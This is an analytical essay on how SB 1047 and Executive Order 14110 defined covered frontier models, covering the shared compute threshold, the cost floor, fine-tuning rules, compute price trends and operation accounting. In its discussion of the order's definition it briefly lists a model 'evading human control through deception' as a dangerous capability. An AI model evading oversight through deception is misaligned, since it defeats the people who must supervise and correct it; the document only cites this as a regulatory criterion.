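# Federal and State Definitions of Covered Frontier Models: SB 1047, Executive Order 14110 and the Risk of Divergence

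## The two definitions and the worry about them

Executive Order 14110 and California's Senate Bill 1047 both sought to place legal duties on the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence models. President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and the California Legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024. Both used the same threshold, 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, to identify those models. The order put the Department of Commerce in charge of changing the threshold later, while the bill gave that job to the state's Government Operations Agency (GovOps). If both had been in force, the two agencies could have changed their thresholds at different times and by different amounts.

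Neither agency did so by a final rule. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Any account of how the two definitions would have worked side by side is therefore a projection.

### What 10^26 operations means

A frontier model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts through many multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) treats integer operations, which use only whole numbers, the same as floating-point operations, which use the computer's format for numbers with a fractional part. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

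The order also required reports on large computing clusters, for which it set a speed threshold of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer. The total and the speed are easy to confuse because the abbreviation "FLOPS" is used for both. The law firm Covington confused them on its blog Inside Global Tech, where it gave the bill's threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which is a million times the order's threshold for clusters.

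In the summer of 2024, every known model seems to have fallen below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reported an estimate of 5×10^25 operations, half the threshold, for Google's Gemini Ultra, which it took to be the largest training run so far. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the threshold, citing an investment fund's post about Meta's Llama 3. Both figures are uncertain, but Foley & Lardner expected models to pass 10^26 within a year, so SB 1047 and the executive order mainly concerned models that nobody had yet built.

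That aim largely explains the choice of compute as the test. SB 1047's duties would have begun before training, and the order covered "planned" training as well as training under way. Before training, a developer has no model to examine, but it can estimate the compute from the number of chips it plans to use, their speed and the length of the run.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 had no such test. It let developers avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying, before training started, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) objected that this put developers in a "perpetual catch-22", because they had to train the model to test it but could not train it until they had made the determination. The Assembly committee quoted the objection, called the arrangement confusing, and removed the exemption in June 2024. It also reasoned that the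 bill rested on the assumption that models above a certain amount of compute are inherently risky, so exempting some of them made little sense.

Compute had another practical advantage. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check on any customer who would use enough compute to train a covered model. Operators can measure how much compute a customer uses, but they have no comparable way to measure how dangerous the customer's unfinished model will be.

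Compute is still only an imperfect proxy for danger, since models below the threshold "are not necessarily risk free" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The threshold can also become too high or too low over time. The Assembly committee thought that better training data and model designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of causing grave harm. It thought it equally possible that models trained with 10^26 operations would turn out to be harmless, and that testing them rigorously would make no sense once far larger models were in use. A number fixed in statute would not change with either development, which is the argument for letting an agency revise it.

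### The order and the bill

The relevant part of Executive Order 14110 was a reporting requirement. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models that show, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that pose serious security risks. Companies had to report their training activities and plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and how the model performed when testers tried to elicit dangerous behaviour. The Secretary was also to define, and regularly update, the "technical conditions" that would determine which models and clusters companies had to report. Until then, the threshold was 10^26. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce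 agency that handled the reporting rule, published a proposal in September 2024 but never finalised it.

SB 1047 would have required much more of developers than the order did. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the Senate first passed it on 21 May. The Assembly held its final vote on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a newly trained "covered model" as one that used more than 10^26 operations and whose training compute cost more than 100 million dollars at average cloud prices. The order had no such cost floor. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm",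 such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

SB 1047 would have required GovOps to issue regulations updating the bill's compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which included seats for academics, industry and the open-source community, would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect. GovOps could not have changed the cost floor, which would have been adjusted automatically for inflation.

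The executive order and SB 1047 used the same compute threshold but attached very different consequences to crossing it. Under the order, a company above the threshold had to give the government information. Under SB 1047, a company that also met the cost floor had to take safety measures and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

### Two claims that are easy to run together

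The worry about these definitions contains two claims. The *divergence claim* is that the federal and state definitions would come to cover different models. The *fragmentation claim* is that this difference would split developers' compliance work, so that they had to do things twice or do them differently under each definition.

The definitions can diverge without causing fragmentation. If Commerce had raised its threshold to 3×10^26 operations while GovOps left the state's at 10^26, a model trained with 2×10^26 operations would have been covered in California but not under the federal definition, setting aside the cost floor and the order's other criteria. Its developer would still have owed the state duties but no longer the federal report, and so would have had less paperwork. A developer that trained a model with 10^27 operations would have been above both thresholds, with the same duties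 as before Commerce acted. Neither developer would have had to duplicate any work because of the mismatch.

Divergence leads to fragmentation only if it makes compliance or planning harder for developers. A developer near the thresholds might have to keep two calculations for the same training run, or follow two rulemakings to plan one model. One threshold might also change after training had begun and disrupt the developer's plans. How serious these problems would be depends on what each law requires and how many developers fall between the two thresholds. Answering those questions requires more than a comparison of the definitions.

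It is at least as easy to overstate the fragmentation claim by blaming diverging definitions for a burden that comes from having two laws with different demands. Even if both thresholds had stayed at 10^26, a developer above them would still have had to report to Commerce under the executive order and, under SB 1047, adopt a safety protocol, undergo an audit and submit a signed statement of compliance to California's Attorney General. The bill's duties expressly applied in addition to those under other laws.

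### Who raised the matter in 2024

At least one law firm, Covington, compared GovOps's power to adjust the bill's threshold with "the Commerce Department's discretion to adjust" the federal one, in *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (13 September 2024). It added that GovOps could not change the cost floor. It did not warn that the two agencies might make the thresholds diverge, or that clients would suffer if they did.

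Two other law firms noted that California could change its threshold but did not mention that Commerce could change its own. In July, Foley & Lardner observed that the bill and the order shared a threshold, and that a state body could adjust the compute figure while the dollar figure stayed fixed. Orrick (2024) made the same comparison that month and added that California could raise or lower the threshold from 2027.

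SB 1047 itself arguably came closest to expressing the worry about divergence, because it would have required GovOps to take into account "similar thresholds used in federal law, guidance, or regulations" when preparing its regulations. A legislature has little reason to include that instruction unless it thinks the state and federal thresholds might differ. However, the Assembly committee cited changes in the technology as its reason for wanting a revision power, and the outside threshold it mentioned for comparison was the European Union's, at 10^25 operations.

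This worry is easy to confuse with a much more prominent complaint in the same debate, that AI rules should come from Washington and a state law would add to a patchwork. In its letter opposing the bill, OpenAI (2024) asked for federal policy "rather than a patchwork of state laws" and argued that federal agencies had the expertise to handle national security risks. The letter does not discuss thresholds or definitions. In a letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a trade coalition called for a national approach to avoid an "increasingly fragmenting" framework. In its request for a veto, also published by CCIA (2024), the coalition urged national consistency and deference to federal guidance on issues that cross national borders.

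CalChamber (2024) warned on 5 April that the bill was "potentially creating inconsistencies with federal regulations", and a coalition letter published by SIIA (2024), the Software and Information Industry Association, repeated the charge in May without the word "potentially". These warnings sound closer to a worry about two moving thresholds than other versions of the complaint do, but the business groups cannot have meant two agencies revising the same number, because the Assembly committee's amendments didn't add California's power to reset its threshold by regulation until June.

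Some opponents did not make even the general argument for federal rules over state ones. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She argued that the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill's requirements and that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open-source models. OpenAI cited her letter in its own and added the argument for federal rules. Newsom even wrote, in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided that it rested on evidence.

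It is therefore safer to treat the worry about diverging definitions as an inference from the two texts than to attribute it to any party to the 2024 debate. This matters because that worry and the complaint about a patchwork of state laws have different remedies. A federal statute overriding state AI laws would address the patchwork complaint, but it would also remove the duties imposed by the state. A mismatch between definitions has a much smaller remedy, since one law can adopt the other's definition while both sets of duties remain in place.

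Both complaints remain, though neither the bill nor the order is in force. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whose analysis runs to June 2026, describes a stated federal goal of displacing the patchwork of state laws and reducing companies' compliance burden. Two new definitions have also appeared. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), again sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. It requires a yearly state report, starting in 2027, to help decide whether its thresholds should change. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets no compute threshold for its "covered frontier models" and instead identifies them through a classified test of cyber capability.

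## Comparing the two definitions line by line

SB 1047 defines a covered model in a single subsection, 22602(e) of the enrolled text. Executive Order 14110 describes a dual-use foundation model in words in section 3(k) and gives interim numerical thresholds in section 4.2(b). The table compares the two definitions, using the figures that California would have applied before 2027.

| | SB 1047 | Executive Order 14110 |
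|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The same |
| Cost of that compute | More than 100 million dollars at average cloud prices | No condition |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | No separate rule | More than 10^23 operations |
| Number of parameters | No condition | At least tens of billions (section 3(k)) |
| Dangerous capabilities | Not part of the definition | High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk, or easy modification to reach it (section 3(k)) |
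| Fine-tuned models | A new covered model at 3×10^25 operations or more, if the cost exceeds 10 million dollars | No rule |
| Copies and modified versions | "Covered model derivatives" | No category |

### The shared number and the cost floor

California chose 10^26 knowing that it was the federal number. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, notes that the bill uses the order's threshold. In explaining the threshold, Wiener argued, as quoted in the analysis, that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with training compute, and that tests on the largest models so far had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. He therefore thought it prudent to test any model above 10^26 before release.

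Both texts set the same numerical threshold, but only the executive order defines a floating-point operation. Its definition covers "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, so storing a value counts as well as multiplying two. Neither text defines training, so it is unclear whether a developer must count abandoned runs or the computing used to generate training data. These gaps would matter only to a developer very close to the threshold.

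The cost floor is a much larger difference. SB 1047 valued the compute at average cloud prices at the start of training, whatever the developer had actually paid, so a company that owned its chips could not have used low internal costs to escape the bill. The developer was to assess the cost itself, but had to do so reasonably.

In 2024, SB 1047's $100 million cost floor was close to the market price of 10^26 operations. The blogger thezvi reports in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, roughly estimated that price at $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. At the higher estimate, every model above 10^26 operations would also have met the cost floor. At the lower estimate, a developer could have exceeded 10^26 by more than 40 per cent before SB 1047 applied, and falling prices would have widened that gap.

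### How the floor got into the bill

The bill that the Senate committee examined in April set no minimum training cost. It covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one trained with enough compute that its developer could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to a 10^26-operation model in 2024. Developers were to judge performance by benchmarks commonly used for advanced models. The second test was meant to cover models that reached the same abilities with less compute as training became more efficient.

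A coalition led by CalChamber objected that there was "little to no certainty as to what this translates to in practice". It added that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. It also said that equating size with risk would miss small but malicious models while burdening large, responsible ones. The Senate Judiciary Committee agreed that the definition was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks were common. Wiener promised to work on the problem.

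The performance test was still in the bill when the Senate passed it on 21 May, but the first Assembly amendment removed it and added the cost floor. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the amended version to 5 June, and FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, attributes the changes to the bill's author. The definition changed from "10^26 operations or similar capability" to, in effect, "10^26 operations and more than 100 million dollars".

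The floor was probably meant to reassure smaller companies. Inside Global Tech describes it as designed to exclude models that small companies develop, and MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes the June amendments as an attempt to balance regulation against the cost of compliance. The bill's supporters had already used the dollar figure as a prediction before the amendment made it a legal condition. Safe Secure AI's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page supporting the bill, still described the older definition but said that the models in question "would cost over $100,000,000 to train".

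The floor gave the bill's defenders a simple answer to the charge that they were regulating startups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, called the requirements "not onerous" partly because they reached only models above the floor. In a letter that the analysis quotes, CalChamber remained concerned about startups and AI research in California.

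Thezvi objected to the change for the opposite reason. "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further," he wrote. The old wording would have covered models trained with less and less compute as training methods improved. Under the new wording, cheaper computing would raise the amount a developer could use without being covered, and better methods would make those uncovered models more capable as well. He also thought the old draft already protected developers of harmless models through the exemption that the Assembly committee later removed.

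However, thezvi doubted that the change would matter much, because the largest developers would soon spend far more than 100 million dollars on a model. That concession is convincing for the most advanced models, but less so for a model that reaches the same abilities a year or two later at a fraction of the price, the case the performance test was meant to catch. On the other hand, a developer can calculate a cost before training starts, whereas it would have had to guess at future benchmark scores.

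Before the 5 June amendment, California's test for newly trained general-purpose models was broader than the order's compute threshold. A developer that used 5×10^25 operations to match the performance of a 10^26-operation model would have had duties under the state bill but would not have had to report to Commerce. The amendment made the state's test narrower, because every newly trained model that met it would also have exceeded the federal threshold.

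### What the order's description added to its numbers

Section 3(k) of the executive order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, was useful across a wide range of contexts, and generally used self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels. The model also had to have capabilities that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if safeguards stopped users from reaching these capabilities.

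How this description relates to the numbers in section 4.2(b) is unclear. On one reading, a company had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of what it could do. On the other, the model also had to fit the description. The text gives some support to the second reading, because the numbers determine which models are subject to the reporting requirements of section 4.2(a), and those requirements concern information about dual-use foundation models. A company that had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model that only forecast the weather could have argued that it had no dual-use foundation model to report on.

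The first reading is probably better. Section 4.2(b) applies to "any model" above the compute thresholds, and section 4.2(a) addresses companies developing *potential* dual-use foundation models, where "potential" makes sense if nobody yet knows what the model can do. The second reading would also leave the order's biological threshold with little purpose, because a model trained mainly on biological sequences is hardly trained on broad data. Practising lawyers seem to have adopted the first reading, since Inside Global Tech calls 10^26 the order's threshold for dual-use foundation models.

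SB 1047 avoided the problem by leaving danger out of its definition of a covered model. As Foley & Lardner observed, the bill selected models by their complexity, unlike a Colorado bill that regulated AI by business sector or application. SB 1047 lists much the same dangers under "critical harm", but they determine what a developer must test for and prevent once its model is covered.

### The biological threshold

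The order set a second compute threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. The order also commissioned a study of how AI could increase biological risks, including the risks from generative models trained on biological data. A specialised biological model might be dangerous at a size that is ordinary for a chatbot.

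SB 1047 had no equivalent to the executive order's lower compute threshold for biological models, although the first critical harm on its list includes mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill covered the biological risk from very large general models but not from small specialised ones. To cover the small models, the legislature would have had to add the lower threshold and also exempt biological models from the cost floor, because 10^23 operations cost about 70,000 dollars at Clark's lower price.

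### Fine-tuned models and derivatives

Fine-tuning means training a finished model on additional data, which changes its weights. It usually takes far less compute than the original training, and another company can do it if it has a copy of the weights. A law that places duties on developers therefore has to settle who is responsible for the fine-tuned model.

Under SB 1047, responsibility for a fine-tuned model depended on the size of the fine-tuning. A company that used at least 3×10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model. For smaller changes, the original developer would have kept some responsibility. It had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against critical harms from both the model and its "covered model derivatives". These derivatives included unmodified copies, copies modified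 by means other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies.

The legislature twice changed the point at which responsibility for a fine-tuned model passed from the original developer to the company that fine-tuned it. In the version of 5 June, this happened once fine-tuning took more than 25 per cent of the original compute. Later that month, the Assembly committee's amendments replaced the percentage with a fixed figure of 3×10^25 operations. That is 30 per cent of the compute used to train a model right at the threshold, but only 3 per cent for a model trained with 10^27 operations. For very large models, responsibility therefore passed to the second company much sooner than under the 5 June version.

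The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted its own figure. It cited a leaked and possibly unreliable estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee took to be roughly 200,000 tokens. The original developer would have been responsible for any fine-tuning between that amount and nearly a third of the original training compute. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. The committee's solution was to let a state agency revise the figure later.

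The $10 million condition was added last. It is not in the California Legislature's text of 3 July but is in the enrolled bill, so it must have been added in one of the two amendments that LegiScan dates to 19 and 22 August. It was apparently meant to spare small companies that adapt other people's models. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the late text, anyone who fine-tunes a model with less than $10 million of compute "is not a developer and has no obligations under the bill".

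The literal wording also left out some fine-tuned models. Suppose a company spends 2 million dollars on fine-tuning a covered model. The result is not a new covered model, because the cost is too low. It is not an unmodified copy, and the clause on other modifications applies only to those "unrelated to fine-tuning". The clause on fine-tuned copies includes those fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, but only if the cost exceeds 10 million dollars. The result is therefore neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless the company also combines the model with other software.

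The gap was substantial. At Clark's two prices, $10 million would have bought between about 9×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 operations. Under the clause, only fine-tuning that used between that amount and 3×10^25 operations would have produced a derivative, so the clause would not have covered the small fine-tunes that worried the Assembly committee.

A drafting error is the most plausible explanation. In the July text, every copy fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 operations was a derivative, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* still describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model. Small companies did not need the cost condition in that clause, because the clause placed duties on the original developer, not on them. A court might well have corrected the mistake, because the bill called for liberal construction to serve its purposes. Even on the literal reading, the original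 developer's safety protocol had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning of any size.

The order has no comparable rules. Its phrase "could be easily modified" takes fine-tuning into account only in classifying the original model, which can count as a dual-use foundation model because someone else could easily make it dangerous. The phrase does not make clear whether a company that fine-tunes such a model must file its own report.

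### Four invented models under both texts

The next table applies SB 1047, as enrolled, and the order to four hypothetical models. It treats the order's numbers as standing alone, which is the more natural reading.

| Model | Covered model under SB 1047? | Reportable under the order? |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model: 2×10^26 operations, 150 million dollars | Yes | Yes |
| A cheaper general-purpose model: 1.2×10^26 operations, 80 million dollars | No, because it is below the cost floor | Yes |
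| A model trained mainly on protein sequences: 10^24 operations | No | Yes, under the biological threshold |
| A second company's fine-tune of the 150-million-dollar model: 4×10^25 operations, 30 million dollars | Yes, with the second company as its developer | Unclear |

The two general-purpose models show how easily a model could have met one definition but not the other. Their costs are $75 million and about $67 million per 10^26 operations, both close to Clark's lower estimate. The developer of the cheaper model would have had to report to Commerce but would have had no duties to California. Under the bill as it stood before 5 June, it would have had duties to both.

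The protein model used ten times the compute of the order's biological threshold but a hundredth of SB 1047's. Its status under the order is a little less certain than that of the general-purpose models, because if a model had to meet the order's description as well as its compute threshold, the developer could have argued that protein sequences are not broad data and that it had nothing to report.

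The fine-tuned model is fairly clearly a covered model under SB 1047, because the bill's definition of a developer expressly includes a company that fine-tunes a derivative on this scale. The rule in 22602(e) leaves some room for objection, since it mentions only the fine-tuning of a covered model, and the second company started from a copy, which is technically a derivative.

Its federal status depends on which operations count toward the total. If only the second company's own operations count, the total is 4×10^25, which is below the threshold. If the original training counts too, the total is 2.4×10^26 and the company must report. Under the wider count, every company that fine-tuned a copy of the original model, even briefly, would also have had to report to Commerce. The narrower count therefore seems more sensible, but the order's text does not require it.

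The definitions shared one number but covered different models, so the claim that they diverged was true even before either agency had revised anything. In both clear mismatches, the developer would have owed the federal report but none of the state's heavier duties. Of the four models, only the fine-tuned one might have been subject to state duties alone.

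## Estimating how coverage shifts as compute gets cheaper and models get larger

The coverage of SB 1047 and the executive order would have diverged even if GovOps and Commerce had both kept the 10^26 threshold. Whether a model met the bill's cost threshold depended on the price of compute, which changes with the chips on the market and the demand for them. A change in price could have altered which models California covered without altering which ones developers had to report to Commerce.

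### The effective state threshold

Dividing the $100 million cost floor by the price of one operation turns it into a number of operations. A newly trained model had to exceed both that number and 10^26 to be covered, so the effective state threshold is whichever is larger:

effective state threshold = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ price per operation)

The $100 million cost floor raises the effective state threshold only when compute costs less than $1 per 10^18 operations, because $100 million then buys more than 10^26 operations. At 80 cents the effective threshold is 1.25×10^26, at 50 cents it is 2×10^26, and at 10 cents it is 10^27. For fine-tuning, the $10 million floor raises the threshold above 3×10^25 operations once the price falls below about 33 cents.

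For newly trained general-purpose models, price changes could therefore have raised the effective state threshold above 10^26 but never lowered it below that, so they could have left some models covered only by the federal definition.

SB 1047's cost floor counted only compute, not salaries or human-written training data, so it did not measure a developer's full investment in a model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend separate cost and compute triggers, either of which would be enough to make a law apply. They reason that cost and compute do not always rise together, since data written by people costs a lot and uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but uses a great deal. SB 1047 instead required a model to meet both conditions, and it calculated cost by multiplying compute by a market price, so the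 floor was in effect a second compute threshold that changed with market prices.

### Converting hourly rents into a price per operation

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so a developer has to convert hours into operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of cloud providers in AI regulation, describes doing this by multiplying the time the chips run by their peak speed and by their utilisation, the share of that peak they reach.

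Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, it performs about 1.4×10^18 operations an hour (989×10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600). A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours, or 146 days on 20,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, which is above SB 1047's $100 million floor. The cost would equal the floor at about $1.42 per chip-hour. That break-even price is calculated rather than measured from a real run, and it varies with utilisation, from $1.07 at 30 per cent to $1.78 at 50 per cent.

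Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An 8-bit operation therefore costs about half as much, but both the bill and the order counted "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of precision. Nvidia's newer B200 is faster still, with a peak of about 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. The table repeats the calculation for both chips, again at 40 per cent utilisation.

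| Chip and number format | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Hourly break-even, $100 million floor | Hourly break-even, $10 million fine-tuning floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70 million | $1.42 | $0.47 |
| H100, 8-bit | 35 million | $2.85 | $0.95 |
| B200, 16-bit | 31 million | $3.24 | $1.08 |
| B200, 8-bit | 15 million | $6.48 | $2.16 |

The 8-bit rows are best cases because developers usually keep some steps at higher precision, and chips tend to reach a smaller share of their peak speed as that peak rises. A real 8-bit run would probably have a break-even price between the two rows for its chip.

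### What happened to prices

When the legislature was debating SB 1047, it was natural to assume that compute would keep getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, the same as Jack Clark's lower estimate, and noted that a given amount of compute gets cheaper over time. Thezvi's objection that the bill would weaken from year to year depended on that trend.

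In 2026 rents rose instead. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand for Anthropic's models, the spread of open models and the money AI companies had raised. By autumn, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, H100 rents had risen 35 per cent since January and B200 rents 120 per cent. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), cites the same data provider but gives 54 and 111 per cent. It adds that rents for both chips had first fallen to about 23 per cent below their January level.

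The next table shows what 10^26 operations would have cost at several of these prices. The two October prices for the H100 come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The spring prices for the B200 come from the investor Tunguz, who cites the Ornn index. The November price comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

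| Chip, hourly price and date | Cost of 10^26 operations, 16-bit | Cost of 10^26 operations, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $1.70, one-year contract, October 2025 | $119 million | $60 million |
| H100 at $2.74, transactions, mid-October 2026 | $192 million | $96 million |
| H100 at $3.53, median advertised price, mid-October 2026 | $248 million | $124 million |
| B200 at $2.31, early March 2026 | $71 million | $36 million |
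| B200 at $4.95, six weeks later | $153 million | $76 million |
| B200 at $9.52, late November 2026 | $294 million | $147 million |

Had SB 1047 been in force, the spring jump in B200 prices would have changed whether some models were covered. A developer starting a 16-bit run of 1.2×10^26 operations in early March would have estimated its cost at about $86 million, so the model would not have been covered. Six weeks later, the same run would have cost about $183 million, enough for the model to be covered. Its federal status would have been the same on both dates. The bill used prices at the start of training, so later price changes would not have affected the status of a model already in training.

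An 8-bit run of 10^26 operations costs less than the floor at one of the two mid-October H100 prices and more than the floor at the other. SB 1047 called for an average of cloud prices but did not specify an index, chip or contract length. The average could therefore include either the on-demand price for a few chips or the much lower price a large customer pays on a long contract.

The choice of chips also affects the average. To deal with quotes "scattered across many venues", SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* uses a separate weighted average for each of three chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* groups chips by age instead. The median advertised price of the newest group rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These medians are a rough guide because the mix of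 chips and sellers in each group changes over time. Still, a developer could reasonably have argued for an average that rose or one that fell.

Inflation would have mattered less than changes in compute prices, such as the B200's, which more than doubled in six weeks. Assuming 3 per cent inflation, the bill's yearly adjustment would have raised the floor to $103 million in 2026 and about $116 million by 2030. Break-even prices would have risen in proportion, from $1.42 to about $1.65 an hour for 16-bit training on an H100.

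### Whether the gap would have reopened

Compute may still get cheaper despite the higher rents of 2026, because newer chips do more work per hour. Prices from a single seller give the cleanest comparison. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates on 1 October to $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200. On the 16-bit assumptions above, that is $3.16 per 10^18 operations on the older H100 and $2.62 on the newer B200. The B200 costs nearly twice as much per hour but about 17 per cent less per operation. Both chips are still well above the $1 per 10^18 operations at which the floor starts to matter.

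*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses a forecast in which chip efficiency improves by a factor of 1.65 a year. If hourly rents stayed flat and prices per operation fell at that rate, the $2.62 price would fall to $1 in about two years. After that, with 3 per cent inflation, the effective state threshold would grow by about 70 per cent a year and reach roughly 5×10^26 operations three years later. Flat rents are a big assumption after 2026, and the date when the threshold starts to rise shifts by years depending on which price the developer uses.

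While open, the gap would have mattered mostly to companies behind the leaders. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the training compute of frontier models, far faster than the effective state threshold would rise in this projection. The leading developers would have easily passed that threshold, as thezvi expected.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) avoids this problem because it has no cost floor, so the price of compute does not affect whether a model is a frontier model. The bill instead protects smaller companies by reserving its heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

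### Which operations count

Two agencies using the same threshold could also have reached different totals for the same model, depending on which compute they counted. A developer often abandons some training runs before one succeeds. It may use other models to write synthetic training data, or train a large "teacher" model and then train a smaller one on the teacher's outputs, which is called distillation. After the main training run, known as pre-training, it usually applies reinforcement learning, which takes compute both to generate the model's attempts at tasks and to strengthen whatever led to success.

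Because SB 1047 did not define training, its threshold could have applied to the final pre-training run alone or to everything that went into the model. SB 53 partly settles this by counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. It does not mention abandoned runs, synthetic data or teacher models.

The federal reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 seems to have applied its threshold to each training run separately, whereas SB 53 adds up the compute used across the stages of a model's training. This is based on a literal reading of a summary on Mondaq, according to which a company would have had to notify BIS if it conducted "any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations.

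The table applies these rules, and the broader one that Casper and colleagues recommend, to a hypothetical model.

| Stage | Operations | BIS proposal, read literally | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned pre-training run | 1×10^25 | A separate run | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | 2×10^25 | Not a training run | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Final pre-training run | 8×10^25 | A separate run | Counted | Counted |
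| Reinforcement learning | 3×10^25 | A separate run | Counted | Counted |
| Figure to compare with 10^26 | | 8×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | 1.4×10^26 |

This model would exceed California's threshold today but would have escaped the federal reporting requirement, although both rules use 10^26 operations. BIS might have avoided that result by treating pre-training and reinforcement learning as one run. Under SB 1047, a developer could have defended any of the three totals. Even with the largest, 1.4×10^26 operations, the model might not have been covered, because that much compute costs only $98 million at Heim and Koessler's price, which is below the bill's $100 million floor. Leaving operations out of the total would also have lowered the cost that the developer compared with that floor.

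BIS did not use the number consistently. In January 2025 it issued an export rule, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which controlled the weights of some advanced models. As the law firm Perkins Coie describes it, the rule covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the threshold applied to the model rather than the training run. A closed model built on an open-weight one was tested separately, on whether the additional training exceeded 2.5×10^25 operations or a 25 per cent share. BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

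Distillation is probably the most important omission in a narrow count. Casper and colleagues give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose widely quoted $6 million budget for its V3 model leaves out the compute used to train R1, a stronger model used to help train V3. They also compare two sets of accounting guidelines. The European Commission's draft for the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to train a teacher model, but the version from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does not. If a state followed one and a federal agency followed the other, they would disagree about whether many distilled models are covered, even if both used the 10^26 threshold.

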